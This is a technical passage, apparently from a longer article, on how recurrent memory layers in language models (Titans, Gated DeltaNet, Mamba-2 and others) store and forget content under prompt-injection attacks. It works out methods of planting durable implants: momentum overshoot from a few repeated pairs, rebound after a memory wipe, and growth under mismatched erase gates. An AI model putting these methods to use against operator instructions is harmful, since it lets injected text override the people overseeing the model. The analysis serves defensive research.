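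A lone odd token and a sustained attack therefore fare differently at first. At an equal total, the layer passes 10% of a lone push into memory at the token where it occurs. In a run of equal pushes, the change at the twentieth token is already 88% of what a plain layer would make. An attacker who can spread a message over many mildly surprising tokens loses little to the averaging. (Repeating one pair does not produce equal pushes, since the error shrinks as the memory learns the pair.)

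The lone token's effect does not average away. To show why, Wang and colleagues draw gradients at random around a fixed mean and compare plain steps with momentum steps of the same total size. At a momentum factor of 0.9, the variance of each step falls by a factor of 19. After 1,000 steps, however, the variance of the end point is only about 1% lower, because the buffer carries the noise of each gradient into later steps.

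Forgetting changes this only a little. By the same calculation with a retention of 0.99, momentum lowers the standard deviation of the random component in memory by 4–5% and leaves the contribution of a steady push unchanged. Momentum smooths the memory's step-to-step changes much more than its final contents.

The delay matters most for corrections. Suppose the memory does not decay and returns 0 at some key. An attacker's token assigns that key the value 1, and the next token restates the original 0. In a plain layer with a step of 1, the restatement removes the implant completely. With a momentum factor of 0.9 and a step of 0.1, only 0.1 of the implant has arrived when the restatement comes, so the error at that point is only 0.1. The momentum buffer still holds most of the attacker's write, and if no later token touches the key, the memory ends up at 0.90.

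The surprise of a correcting token depends on what the memory returns at that moment, which does not include the part of the earlier write still in the momentum buffer. A single restatement works fully only if it comes after that write has finished, and it then takes about 22 tokens to deliver 90% of its effect. Repeating a system prompt's key instruction right after untrusted text therefore gives less protection in a layer with momentum than in one without, even though the total write is the same.

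### Overshoot

When the same key keeps returning, the memory and the buffer act on each other. The error drives the buffer and the buffer changes the memory, which changes the next error. Huang and colleagues analyse this as a second-order system, much like a weight on a spring. They hold the gates constant and compute the eigenvalues of the matrix that takes memory and buffer from one token to the next. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one pattern in the two together changes at each token. For patterns that do not involve the current key, the factors are simply $r$ and $\eta$. For the current key, with $c$ as the scale on new surprise, they are

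$$\lambda_\pm=\tfrac12\Bigl(r+\eta-r\beta c\;\pm\sqrt{(r+\eta-r\beta c)^2-4r\eta}\Bigr)$$

If the number under the root is negative, the eigenvalues are complex, and the readout overshoots its target and oscillates around it with shrinking amplitude. Gated DeltaNet cannot oscillate this way when $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, because its eigenvalues are all real and positive. With a retention of 0.99 and a momentum factor of 0.9, oscillation begins once $r\beta c$ exceeds about 0.002. The cap in Momentum DeltaNet allows 0.01 at that retention with $c=1$, so the limits do not prevent oscillation. At 0.01, a full cycle takes about 69 tokens, over which the amplitude shrinks to 2% of its starting value.

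Huang and colleagues regard damped oscillation as useful because it lets the memory represent patterns that a purely decaying one cannot. They worry more about eigenvalues with negative real parts, which make the readout flip sign from token to token. They write that these flips can cause transient amplification, in which the memory grows for a while before it shrinks, even when the spectral radius (the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues) is below 1. They therefore cap $\beta$ at $1-r$ and set a minimum for the momentum factor. When $c$ is at its maximum of 2, the formula gives positive real parts for any minimum above 0.125, so both values they give (0.37 and 0.14) are high enough.

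Their ablations only partly support the explanation. Training failed at step 70 without the minimum and at the first step without the upper limit on retention. But removing the cap on $\beta$ makes sign flips possible again, and the model still trained normally without it, losing only 0.4 points on retrieval.

Positive real parts do not rule out temporary growth. In *Transient growth of accelerated optimization algorithms* (2021), Mohammadi, Samuelson and Jovanović studied the "heavy-ball" method, the kind of momentum Titans uses. On a strongly convex problem, plain gradient descent with a suitable step size never moves further from the solution, but a stable heavy-ball method can. For a quadratic problem with 1,000 times as much curvature in its steepest direction as in its flattest, and with settings tuned for speed, their bounds put the worst-case peak at 7.5 to 9 times the starting error,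 after about 16 steps. The size of the peak depends on the starting conditions, as *Non-monotone Behavior of the Heavy Ball Method* (2018) also shows. When trusted text resumes after an attack, a memory layer's starting conditions include the contents of the momentum buffer, which the attacker has just filled.

An attacker could use this by repeating a pair a few times and then stopping. Suppose the step is 0.1, the momentum factor is 0.9, retention is full, and the layer processes tokens one at a time, without the chunking described earlier. After five copies, the memory returns 1.03 times the target value and the write looks finished. But the momentum buffer is still large, and if the key does not come up again, the readout climbs to 3.3 times the target, whereas a plain layer with the same total step would have stopped at 1. A retention of 0.99 lowers the peak to 2.6. More copies would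 help the defender, because each one after the fifth pushes the value back down.

The same example shows why small steps matter for the equivalence results. If both steps are ten times smaller, 0.48 of the target remains after the five copies with momentum, and 0.41 remains without it.

This overshoot is an inference from the equations, and nobody seems to have tested it on a trained model. If it works, it would be better suited to drowning out other content than to planting an exact value. Both Titans and Momentum DeltaNet normalise a readout before passing it on, so an oversized value keeps its direction but crowds out whatever else the query retrieves. An oversized value also does more damage to trusted entries with overlapping keys. The gate limits in Momentum DeltaNet reduce the overshoot but don't eliminate it. At a retention of 0.99, they keep the stored value below the target after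 five copies, but at a retention of 0.9 with the largest allowed $\beta$ and $c=1$, the same five copies push it to a peak of about 1.4 times the target.

Research on noisy optimisation also gives reason to doubt that momentum protects by averaging. In *Accelerated Gradient Methods with Biased Gradient Estimates*, Gürbüzbalaban, Syed and Aybat (2025) allow gradient errors to be biased or even adversarial. They find that settings that converge faster also react more strongly to errors. With standard settings, heavy-ball momentum was faster and riskier than plain gradient descent. Their problems have a single fixed optimum, unlike a memory reading changing text, but a similar trade-off applies to a layer trained to store facts quickly.

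### A case where momentum helps the defender

In distributed training, a central server combines gradients from many machines, some of which may be Byzantine, meaning that an attacker controls them and can make them send anything. The server can discard extreme gradients, for example by taking a median. Attackers get around this by sending gradients that are only slightly wrong, so that the error is hidden in the normal variation between honest machines. These small errors all point the same way, so they add up over many rounds even though no single round looks suspicious.

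In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove that this attack can defeat any server that ignores past rounds. They instead have every machine send its momentum, an average of its own recent gradients, rather than its latest gradient. The noise in honest machines' gradients is independent from round to round, so averaging shrinks it, while the attacker's consistent error remains and stands out. The server then limits how far any one machine can pull the result away from the previous round's. In tests with 25 machines training an image classifier, momentum generally improved every combining rule they tried, against several attacks. Against one of the hidden-error attacks, their own rule nearly matched training without an attacker.

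In distributed training, as in the buffer of a memory layer, momentum separates the noise in honest updates from a consistent push. The server in distributed training uses this separation to find the attacker and limit their influence, whereas a memory layer writes the consistent push into its memory.

The defence depends on having several sources to compare. Karimireddy and colleagues state that the error can be unlimited if attackers control more than half of the machines, and that no method converges if a different set of machines can turn malicious in each round. A memory layer reads one stream into one buffer, and the attacker may have written every recent token in that stream. The layer has no record of who supplied which surprise and no honest majority to compare it against. Several documents about the same question would come closer to the distributed case, but only if the layer kept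 a separate buffer for each and compared the buffers before writing to memory. Even then, a true fact that only one document mentions would look like an attack.

### The missing experiment

Searches have turned up no experiment that compares attacks on a memory layer with and without momentum. The closest work studies attacks on other parts of a system. *BadEngram* (2026) trains a backdoor into a gated memory component, which requires the attacker to change the model's parameters before anyone uses it. In its tests, training only the gate's parameters never produced the backdoor. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) covers attacks on the records that agents save and read back, including one that succeeded more than 80% of the time after poisoning less than 0.1% of the stored material. Neither paper covers an update rule that keeps writing to memory after the attacker's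 text has ended.

Someone with a trained Titans model could answer part of this question without running an attack, by logging the step sizes and momentum factors on ordinary text and calculating the total weight each surprise receives. If the totals are similar to the write strengths of a Gated DeltaNet trained on the same data, momentum mostly delays ordinary writes. Repeating the measurement on text optimised to raise the total would show how much more an attacker can raise it.

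## Decay: what it removes from memory and what it leaves

Two parts of the update can remove an attacker's write from memory. The forgetting gate shrinks it at every token, and the delta rule overwrites it when a later token brings an overlapping key. Time alone may not clear the write, because what decay removes depends on what the model reads next, and in one recent design old content can grow.

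### Half-lives

The half-life of an implant is the number of tokens in which decay alone halves its weight in memory. With a constant retention $r$, the weight after $n$ tokens is $r^n$, so

$$n_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln r}$$

| Retention | Half-life (tokens) | Tokens until 1% is left | Share left after 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 458 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 | 0.00005 |
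| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 46,049 | 0.37 |

These retention rates are illustrative. Raising the rate by less than one percentage point lets an implant keep half its weight through a long article instead of fading within a few sentences.

A real gate's retention changes from token to token. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, express the decay of an earlier write as the product of all retentions since then, so an implant has halved once that product reaches one half. One token with a retention of 0.5 decays the implant as much as 69 tokens at 0.99. An average of logged retentions can therefore mislead an operator. If 99 tokens have a retention of 1 and one token has 0.1, the average is 0.991, which suggests that 40% of the implant survives when only 10% does.

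Momentum slightly delays the implant's decay to half its peak. With a retention of 0.99 and a momentum factor of 0.9, the decay takes about 79 tokens, because the momentum buffer is still adding to the implant for part of that time.

### Uniform decay, decay per channel, and erasure at one key

Titans and Gated DeltaNet apply one retention number to the whole memory. Cerruti and colleagues point out that this lets the layer clear stale content directly but makes it less selective than the pure delta rule, which edits only what the current key addresses. Kimi Delta Attention sets a separate retention number for each key dimension, or channel.

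The table shows how much of the attacker's value remains at the implant's key, $(0.6,\,0.8)$, over 100 tokens. In the last two columns, the last token or the last four tokens have exactly that key, with a writing strength of 0.5. The numbers are calculated from the update rules and exclude any new value stored at the key.

| Rule | Key never used again | Used once more | Used four more times |
|---|---|---|---|
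| Delta rule, no decay | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Uniform decay of 0.99, no delta rule | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Gated DeltaNet, retention 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Kimi Delta Attention, retentions 0.99 and 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The second row describes a layer like Mamba-2, which adds new pairs without subtracting the old answer. If the key appears again, the delta rule removes the old answer much faster than decay does, since one token at this writing strength removes as much as 69 tokens of decay at a retention of 0.99. Only decay removes anything if the key doesn't appear again and the other keys are orthogonal to it.

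Most later keys will overlap slightly with the implant's key. A token whose key overlaps by 0.6 removes 18% of the implant at a writing strength of 0.5. Repeating that token can never remove more than 36%, because its writes affect only the part of the implant's key that lies along the token's own key. Gupta, Das and Gupta (2026) prove in *The Query Knows What to Forget* that a write along one key cannot change what the memory returns for any query orthogonal to that key. If a later question produces a query somewhat different from the correction's key, the part of the query orthogonal to that key still retrieves the old content.

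Many small overlaps between keys add up and erode the implant. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.09, so a token with a random key and a writing strength of 0.5 removes 0.4% of the implant on average. Without a forgetting gate, this gives the implant a half-life of 177 tokens. But keys from real text are not random and probably cluster around common topics and phrases, so an implant at an address that ordinary text rarely uses would last longer. Legitimate entries at rarely used addresses erode in the same way.

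Gupta and colleagues try to close the gap with a second erase direction, which the layer derives from the current query. In both training runs of their 340-million-parameter models, retrieval of a single hidden item improved at every length beyond the training length. At 16,000 tokens it rose from 22% to 40% in one run and from 21% to 60% in the other. However, their update still changes the memory only along the current key. It measures the interfering content and writes a compensating amount at that key, so the current query returns less of that content. An implant at an address orthogonal to that key is unchanged, and a later query aimed at its address would retrieve it.

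Unlike uniform decay, per-channel decay changes the direction of an implant's address as well as its size. In the example, the first channel retains 0.99 per token and the second 0.999. After 100 tokens, the address has shrunk from $(0.6,\,0.8)$ to $(0.22,\,0.72)$, so it points mostly along the slower channel. The implant's half-life at its original key is about 288 tokens, but no single half-life describes its whole decay because the part in the first channel fades faster.

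The changed address also makes a later correction incomplete. Suppose a token overwrites the value at the original key with a writing strength of 1. The implant's contribution at that key falls to zero, but a query at $(-0.8,\,0.6)$, which is orthogonal to the key and originally returned nothing, still returns 26% of the attacker's value. Under uniform decay the address keeps its direction, so the same overwrite would remove the implant completely. An attacker who has the model's weights could also look for text whose keys lie mostly in channels that usually decay slowly. How much this would help depends on how the gates respond to the text that follows.

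### Shrinking an implant doesn't remove it from the readout

Uniform decay multiplies the implant and every older entry by the same number, so the ratio between them never changes. Suppose an operator's instruction is 500 tokens older than an equally strong implant. At a retention of 0.999 per token, the instruction has decayed to 61% of its original weight when the implant is written, and it stays at 61% of the implant's weight from then on. At a retention of 0.99, it stays at 0.7% of the implant's weight. Decay always weakens the earlier of two writes more, which helps the attacker because their text comes after the operator's in the threat model.

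The absolute size of the memory matters less than one might expect. In Gated DeltaNet, Yang and colleagues normalise the readout before the output projection. Momentum DeltaNet, whose design Huang and colleagues describe in detail, uses RMSNorm for this, which divides the vector from each head by the root mean square of its entries:

$$N(y)=\frac{y}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i y_i^2+\varepsilon}}$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If decay multiplies the whole memory by 0.01, every readout shrinks by the same factor, and the division cancels that factor. The readout $(0.9,\,2.8)$ from the first worked example becomes $(0.43,\,1.35)$ after normalisation. After 458 tokens at a retention of 0.99, with no new writes that affect this query, the raw readout is $(0.009,\,0.028)$, but the normalised one is still about $(0.43,\,1.35)$. The output gate that follows doesn't reflect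 the decay either, since the layer computes the gate from the current token.

The value of $\varepsilon$ does matter when the readout is very small. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a readout whose entries started at a typical size of 1 loses about 30% of its normalised size once the raw entries have shrunk to 0.003. At a retention of 0.99, this takes about 570 tokens, which is more than eight half-lives.

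New content displaces the implant from a readout, and decay sets how quickly this can happen. A new write whose key overlaps with the query by 0.1 contributes a tenth of its value to the readout, which only slightly disturbs a fresh implant of the same strength at the query's own address. After 229 tokens at a retention of 0.99, the implant has shrunk to a tenth of its original strength, and a new write like this contributes as much as the implant does. Without decay, it would still contribute only a tenth as much. Displacement requires later text that overlaps with the query.

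Even a token that abruptly clears the memory in Gated DeltaNet leaves something behind, because the retention is strictly between 0 and 1. If 1% remains, a query that overlaps with no later key gets the same normalised readout as before. Most queries will overlap with a later key, though, and for those, a new write has a hundred times as much influence relative to the old content as it would have had without the clearing.

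The delta rule also puts anything mentioned only once at a disadvantage. When a key recurs, its entry has decayed slightly since the last time, and the layer writes to reduce the resulting error. With a retention of 0.99 and a writing strength of 0.5, a pair that occurs at every token settles at 99% of its full value, while a pair that occurred once keeps decaying. Decay therefore weakens an implant relative to whatever later text repeats. It also weakens an operator's instruction that appears only at the start, and the repeated writes would preserve an attacker's claim that the user or the model keeps restating.

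Retrieval tests fit this account. Yang and colleagues placed a single item in a long text and asked models with 1.3 billion parameters to recall it. The table gives the models' accuracy for two kinds of surrounding text.

| Model | Decay | Delta rule | Repeated filler, 8,000 tokens | Real essays, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | no | yes | 98.8% | 18.6% |
| Mamba-2 | yes | no | 30.4% | 56.2% |
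| Gated DeltaNet | yes | yes | 91.8% | 92.2% |

When the filler text repeats, the delta rule soon stops changing the memory, so a DeltaNet keeps the item indefinitely. Filler made of essays keeps adding new key-value pairs, and without decay these accumulate until the item can no longer be distinguished. Yang and colleagues conclude that decay harms retention and helps filtering.

In the essay test, decay made a single early item easier to retrieve because it removed other stored content that would have obscured it. To an attacker, an implant is such an item. Gated DeltaNet's advantage shrank as the essay text got longer, and its accuracy fell to 29.6% at 8,000 tokens. A forgetting gate can therefore help an implant survive over moderate distances but still lose it over longer ones. The test used small models recalling harmless numbers, and nobody placed the item to resist removal.

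### When an erase step makes the memory grow

In Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, the memory as a whole cannot grow unless the layer writes something new, because the retention is at most 1 and the delta rule's erase step never lengthens what is stored. A single query can still retrieve more of a stored value after an erase step than before it. For example, the query $(0.6,\,0.8)$ retrieves 60% of the value of an entry at the address $(1,0)$. A token with key $(0.6,\,-0.8)$ and a writing strength of 1 shortens the entry's address to 80% of its length, but the same query then retrieves 77% of the value. The total size of the memory limits such increases.

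Gated DeltaNet-2 lacks this limit. Its predecessors use the same key twice when they erase: they read the old content at $k$ and subtract a share of it along $k$. Hatamizadeh and colleagues wanted finer control over what the layer erases, so they gave each key channel its own erase gate. With $\bar M$ for the memory after decay, $b$ for the erase gates, $w$ for the write gates and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the update is

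$$M_{\text{new}}=\bar M+\bigl(w\odot v-\bar M(b\odot k)\bigr)k^\top$$

The layer reads the old content at the reweighted key $b\odot k$ but subtracts it along the original key $k$. If these vectors point in different directions, the layer can subtract the wrong amount, or even an amount with the wrong sign.

*KDA+* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in two dimensions, with figures rounded here. The memory holds a value at the address $(0.655,\,-0.755)$, and a token arrives with key $(0.894,\,0.447)$ and erase gates $(0.2,\,0.8)$. The memory returns 0.248 of the value at the true key and $-0.153$ of it at the key reweighted by the erase gates. The erase step subtracts this negative amount, which adds to the entry, so the memory then returns 0.401 of the value at the true key. The length of the address grows from 1 to 1.048. A retention of 0.99 reduces it only to 1.038, so the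 memory is still larger than it was before the token arrived.

The next token in the example, with key $(0.447,\,0.894)$ and erase gates $(0.8,\,0.2)$, turns the address back to its original direction and lengthens it by another 3.8%. If these two tokens alternate and write nothing new, the entry doubles about every 19 tokens, whereas decay at 0.99 alone would halve it every 69 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, an erase step in Gated DeltaNet-2 lengthens some stored content unless the reweighted key points in the same direction as the key. Decay can outweigh this lengthening only if retention is low enough (below about 0.95 in the example). They also prove that the memory can grow without limit after a single write, even when every gate lies between 0 and 1 and nothing more is written.

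The eigenvalues of the erase step do not reveal this growth, because none of them exceeds 1 in size. They describe what happens when the same step repeats, but here the growth comes from different steps that happen to line up. Gupta and colleagues check the stability of the query-derived erase direction by confirming that one eigenvalue stays unchanged. That check also calls for caution, because a second direction orthogonal to the key can increase the mismatch between where the layer reads and where it subtracts.

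Zhang and colleagues also saw this growth outside constructed examples. They trained a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet-2 model with 1.6 billion parameters on sequences of 65,536 tokens, and one run failed at step 2,058. When they replayed the sequence that caused the failure, the memory of the one head they examined grew until it overflowed, which they first observed at token 52,736. They then replayed it again with all writes after the first 64 tokens set to zero, keeping the keys, gates and retentions from the original run. The memory kept growing after the writes stopped. In Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention models at the same training step, given the same text, the memory decayed.

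In that head, about 90% of the tokens had a combined erase-and-decay step that could lengthen some content, by up to 13.5%. In the ordinary replay, nearly all of the memory's content also collapsed into a single direction. After that, almost every query retrieves the same value vector, differing only in sign and size, and normalisation removes the difference in size. An implant aligned with that direction would dominate the head's output, and a trusted entry in another direction would be lost even without a forgetting token. Which content ends up aligned depends on every key and gate in the sequence, so the replay doesn't show that an attacker could arrange it.

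The head comes from an early stage of a failed training run, so its numbers are weak evidence about a finished model. But across pure and hybrid models, 3 of 8 pretraining runs and 4 of 8 fine-tuning runs from random weights ended in numerical failure. One pretraining run finished with a normal loss even though it had produced a memory entry of about $3\times10^{36}$ during training. A normal loss therefore doesn't establish that old content is shrinking.

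KDA+ restores the symmetry by applying the square root of each erase gate on both sides, so that the layer reads and subtracts along the same vector. Zhang and colleagues prove that the layer's memory cannot grow without new writes. In purely recurrent models, the change raised the average score on long-context tasks at 128,000 tokens from 4.8% to 11.6%. Kimi Delta Attention scored 10.0%. There are two other repairs. One keeps the original erase gates and strengthens decay whenever an erase step could cause growth. The other keeps the original decay and makes the erase gates more alike across channels.

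All of these repairs limit how large old content can grow, but none forces it to shrink. With retention near 1 and no overlapping keys, an implant in KDA+ stays close to full strength. The Kimi and Qwen models described earlier use the older symmetric rules, so old content cannot grow this way in them.

### A full wipe that misses the buffer

Behrouz and colleagues write that the forgetting gate in Titans can clear the entire memory. However, the gate doesn't clear the momentum buffer, which may still contain an unfinished write when the layer adds it to the emptied memory.

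Suppose ordinary tokens follow an attacker's surprise, each with a momentum factor of 0.9 and a retention of 0.99, except that the fifth sets retention to zero. The memory also holds an honest entry, written so long ago that none of it remains in the momentum buffer. No later key overlaps with either entry's key. The attacker's weights are relative to its first write, and the honest entry's are relative to its weight when the attack arrives. These figures are calculated from the equations, not measured.

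| Tokens after the attack | Attacker's share left in buffer | Implant in memory | Implant without the wipe | Honest entry in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 0.96 |
| 5 (wipe) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 4.56 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.69 | 6.46 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.17 | 4.09 | 7.60 | 0 |
| 29 | 0.05 | 4.63 | 7.75 | 0 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 2.50 | 4.03 | 0 |

The wipe cuts the implant from 4.01 to 0.59, but the momentum buffer rebuilds the implant and not the honest entry, which never returns. Twelve tokens later the implant is stronger than it was just before the wipe, and it peaks at about 4.6 times the first write. The wipe therefore helps the attacker relative to the honest content, because it leaves the implant as one of the few things in memory. Titans also normalises its readouts, so the implant's reduced size offers little protection.

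The rebound is smaller when the wipe comes later. A wipe $s$ tokens after the attack leaves $0.9^s$ of the surprise in the buffer, and with these gates the implant later peaks at 7.84 times that amount. The peak is 7.1 for a wipe after one token, 2.7 after ten tokens, and just under 1 after 20. An operator who triggers forgetting as soon as the untrusted text ends would therefore do so when the wipe is least effective, unless the attacker's surprising token came well before the end.

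A complete wipe happens only when the momentum factor and the retention both reach zero at the same token, leaving only that token's own write in memory. Titans allows this, and a sharp change of topic might well trigger both, but separate projections compute the two gates and nothing in the equations links them. In Momentum DeltaNet, the minimum momentum factor prevents a complete wipe.

Chunking causes another problem after a wipe. Until the chunk ends, Titans measures surprise against the old memory, which still holds the wiped content. Suppose the memory returned $(3,1)$ for a trusted key, one token clears the memory, and a later token in the same chunk restates the trusted pair. Because the old memory returns the right value, the measured surprise is zero and the layer writes nothing. The trusted entry stays empty until the text repeats it in a later chunk. In Gated DeltaNet, whose chunked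 algorithm matches the token-by-token rule, the restatement would restore a share of the entry equal to the writing strength.

### High and low settings together

With constant gates, retention and the momentum factor together determine how long the implant lasts and how much honest content remains beside it. The table uses retention of 0.99 (high) or 0.5 (low) and a momentum factor of 0.9 (high) or 0.1 (low), again with no overlapping later keys.

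| Retention | Momentum factor | Peak of the implant (first write = 1) | Tokens until it is below 0.1 | Older honest content left after 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 7.84, after 24 tokens | 468 | 0.90 |
| High | Low | 1.09, after 1 token | 240 | 0.90 |
| Low | High | 1.51, after 2 tokens | 30 | 0.001 |
| Low | Low | 1.00, at once | 4 | 0.001 |

High retention with a high momentum factor gives the largest and longest-lasting implant, but most of the legitimate content survives. Lowering only the momentum factor cuts the implant's peak by 86% without losing any older content. The implant still lasts for hundreds of tokens, because only retention determines how fast it decays once the momentum buffer is empty.

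The implant keeps the most weight relative to older honest content when retention is low and the momentum factor is high. After ten tokens, the implant still has 0.78 of its initial weight, while older honest content has fallen to a thousandth of its initial weight. An operator who looked only at retention would see strong forgetting and might assume the memory was clean. When both are low, the implant is gone after a few tokens, along with nearly everything else.

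A memory with a retention of 0.5 at every token would be useless for long texts, so a model would have the retention values in the two lower rows only for short stretches. What the gates learn in training determines how often that happens and whether momentum falls at the same time.

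## Do trained models forget what they should?

A forgetting gate can clear a memory or preserve it, but what it does on real text depends on training. The model is trained to predict the next token, so if the training texts never overfill the memory, training puts little pressure on the model to forget anything. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in Mamba-2.

### Mamba-2 keeps too much

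The released Mamba-2 models were trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues hid a five-digit passkey in repetitive filler and asked for it at the end. All but the smallest model retrieved it almost perfectly from texts of up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens, they retrieved it poorly or not at all, even when it was among the most recent tokens. A memory that decays steadily should lose the oldest items first.

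In three of the eight heads the researchers then plot from one layer, more than 99.7% of the first token's write remained in memory after 8,000 tokens. If the retention rate per token is constant, the write's half-life in those heads is over 1.8 million tokens.

They also made the models forget without retraining them. One method multiplied every retention by 0.9999, which caps the half-life at 6,931 tokens, and multiplied every write by 0.75. The other subtracted what remained of all writes older than a fixed number of tokens, leaving only the recent ones. This subtraction is exact in Mamba-2 because its memory is a plain weighted sum of writes. Both methods lowered the prediction error on long texts, but the weaker writes hurt performance on short ones.

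Two further experiments suggest why the gates keep so much. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a model with 370 million parameters on 512-token texts and tested it at intervals. As training went on, the model got better at finding passkeys within 512 tokens but worse in longer texts, so it started out forgetting and gradually stopped.

In the second, they varied the size of the memory state and the length of the training texts. A model counted as having learned to forget if its loss on million-token prompts never exceeded twice its maximum within the training length. The shortest training length that achieved this grew linearly with state size:

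$$T_{\text{forget}}=5.172\,N_S-4.469$$

Here $N_S$ appears to be in millions of numbers and $T_{\text{forget}}$ in thousands of tokens, since those units fit the reported sizes. The 370-million-parameter model has a state of 12.9 million numbers, so it would need training texts of about 62,000 tokens, nearly eight times as long as those used for the released version. The line is only a rough guide, because it is based on at most five model sizes and gives a negative length for the smallest.

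A model that has learned to forget can still keep a distinctive item for a long time. After further training on longer texts, the 370-million-parameter model almost always found the passkey in 256,000 tokens of filler. An attacker's sentence in equally monotonous text might last just as long.

Chen and colleagues found a similar failure in Mamba-1 and a milder one in RWKV-6, another recurrent model. They explicitly exclude Gated DeltaNet and Titans, which have ways of removing content besides decay. Their threshold therefore can't be applied to the Kimi and Qwen models.

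### What later work changed

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, confirmed much of the pattern. Short training texts and long training runs both made models fail on longer inputs, and larger models needed longer texts. But they offer a different explanation, that a model fails because its memory reaches states it never encountered in training.

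They fixed this by starting each training text with the final memory state of an unrelated text. After 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models that had learned from 2,000-token texts could handle 128,000 tokens. The repaired models had larger numbers in memory at almost every position, so a full memory can't be the whole problem. The result also shows that long training texts aren't always necessary, although the threshold had seemed to imply they were.

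I find these results hard to reconcile completely.

Chen and colleagues also carried the memory over from one training sequence to the next, 12 at a time, but still found a threshold. Their million-token test is stricter, which may explain part of the difference.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also measured how much the start of a text affects later predictions, by comparing a model's predictions with and without it. This nearly measures memory-write exposure, with the opening as the attacker's span. When a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters read text four times its training length, the opening tokens had a disproportionate effect, which the extra training removed. The opening could have a large effect by disrupting how the model reads newer text, even if the model doesn't follow the opening's content.

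*Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) reviews several competing explanations and concludes that the cause remains unclear. *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs* (2025) notes that methods which prevent collapse on long inputs don't guarantee that the memory holds all the relevant content.

### The retrieval tests in the Titans paper

Behrouz and colleagues gave several models a passkey test on non-hostile text. The models had trained on 4,000-token texts, and the last two columns show results on longer ones. The Titans row shows results for the memory module alone, without attention.

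| Model | Forgetting gate | Corrects old values | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | no | yes | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| Mamba-2 | yes | no | 98.6% | 61.4% | 31.0% | 5.4% |
| DeltaNet | no | yes | 96.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 71.4% |
| Titans memory | yes | yes | 99.8% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 96.2% |

Behrouz and colleagues attribute the gaps to what each model lacks. TTT, an earlier design that also writes to memory by gradient descent, has neither momentum nor a forgetting gate. Mamba-2 can't correct individual entries, and DeltaNet has no gate.

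The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because Titans differs from every other model in the table in at least two ways. It adds a gate and momentum to what TTT has, and its memory is deeper than that of DeltaNet or Mamba-2. Gated DeltaNet would have been a closer comparison, but it is missing from this test. On the passkey task, the only other model with a gate did worst.

Results on a harder version of the test, labelled N, are stronger evidence that the gate helps. At 2,000 tokens, Mamba-2 scored 98.4%, against 60.2% for TTT and 47.2% for DeltaNet. By 16,000 tokens, all three had fallen below 6%, while the Titans memory still scored 80.2%.

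Mamba-2 also fails differently here than in *Stuffed Mamba*. Its passkey accuracy has already dropped at 4,000 tokens, which is within its training length. Yang and colleagues saw a similar decline in their own tests and attribute it to decay that is too fast. The amount of training may explain why one Mamba-2 forgets too quickly and another too slowly. The models in the Titans paper were trained on roughly 37 to 88 tokens per parameter. In one of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's experiments, a small Mamba-2 began to fail on longer texts only after about 150 tokens per parameter.

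### An independent rebuild

Di Nepi and colleagues tested their reimplementation of Titans on three tasks. It scored an F1 of 0.043 at filling in masked words in news articles, compared with 0.040 without the memory and 0.042 for a conventional transformer. The memory raised the mean reciprocal rank (a measure of how high the right film appears in the list) from 0.34 to 0.44 on film recommendations, just short of an established model's 0.45. The memory alone had a lower error than the best baseline on a forecasting task, 0.487 against 0.493, but the original Titans paper reports 0.420 on the same dataset.

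These results support the claim that the memory is useful. They don't show whether it retains or forgets the right things over long texts, because the context-length tests used sequences of only 128 to 512 tokens.

Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the rest of the model and updated only the memory on news text. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy and F1 had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further updates slowly lowered both. They suggest that the frozen projections no longer matched the changing memory. The small change in these scores offers little reassurance about implants, because an average over many articles can hide a large change at one key.

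### What builds up without decay

Without decay, old writes keep their full weight and come to outnumber new ones. Suppose every write has the same strength and no keys overlap. After 1,000 tokens, the latest 69 writes make up 6.9% of the total weight in a memory without decay. At a retention of 0.99, they make up half. Without decay, a new implant therefore starts as a small part of the memory, but its weight never fades.

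*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) offers some evidence from trained models. Young trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into reusable components, and gave each component the same form as a single memory write. In the main test, Young replaced one of the model's writes with a matching component and checked whether this disturbed the final prediction less than deleting the write did. The replacement disturbed it less 92.4% of the time in Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, but only 48.3% of the time, no better than chance, in a DeltaNet layer without a gate.

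In that DeltaNet layer, a single direction accounted for 97.79% of the variance in the memory state. Young explains that this direction combines all earlier writes, so the accumulated history matters more than the current write.

The gate may not be the only reason for the difference. The models differ in size and training as well, and Young notes that one direction also dominates the gated Qwen state. The replacement test also fell to chance, at 48%, in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that does have gates. (An appendix says that the test works across the whole Qwen range, which contradicts this result.)

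Young also showed that a few writes can steer a model. Writing a chosen direction into one head at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal strength, made moderately likely target words appear in every continuation, up from a third of them. This required direct access to the memory, which an attacker who only supplies text doesn't have.

### How quickly current open models forget

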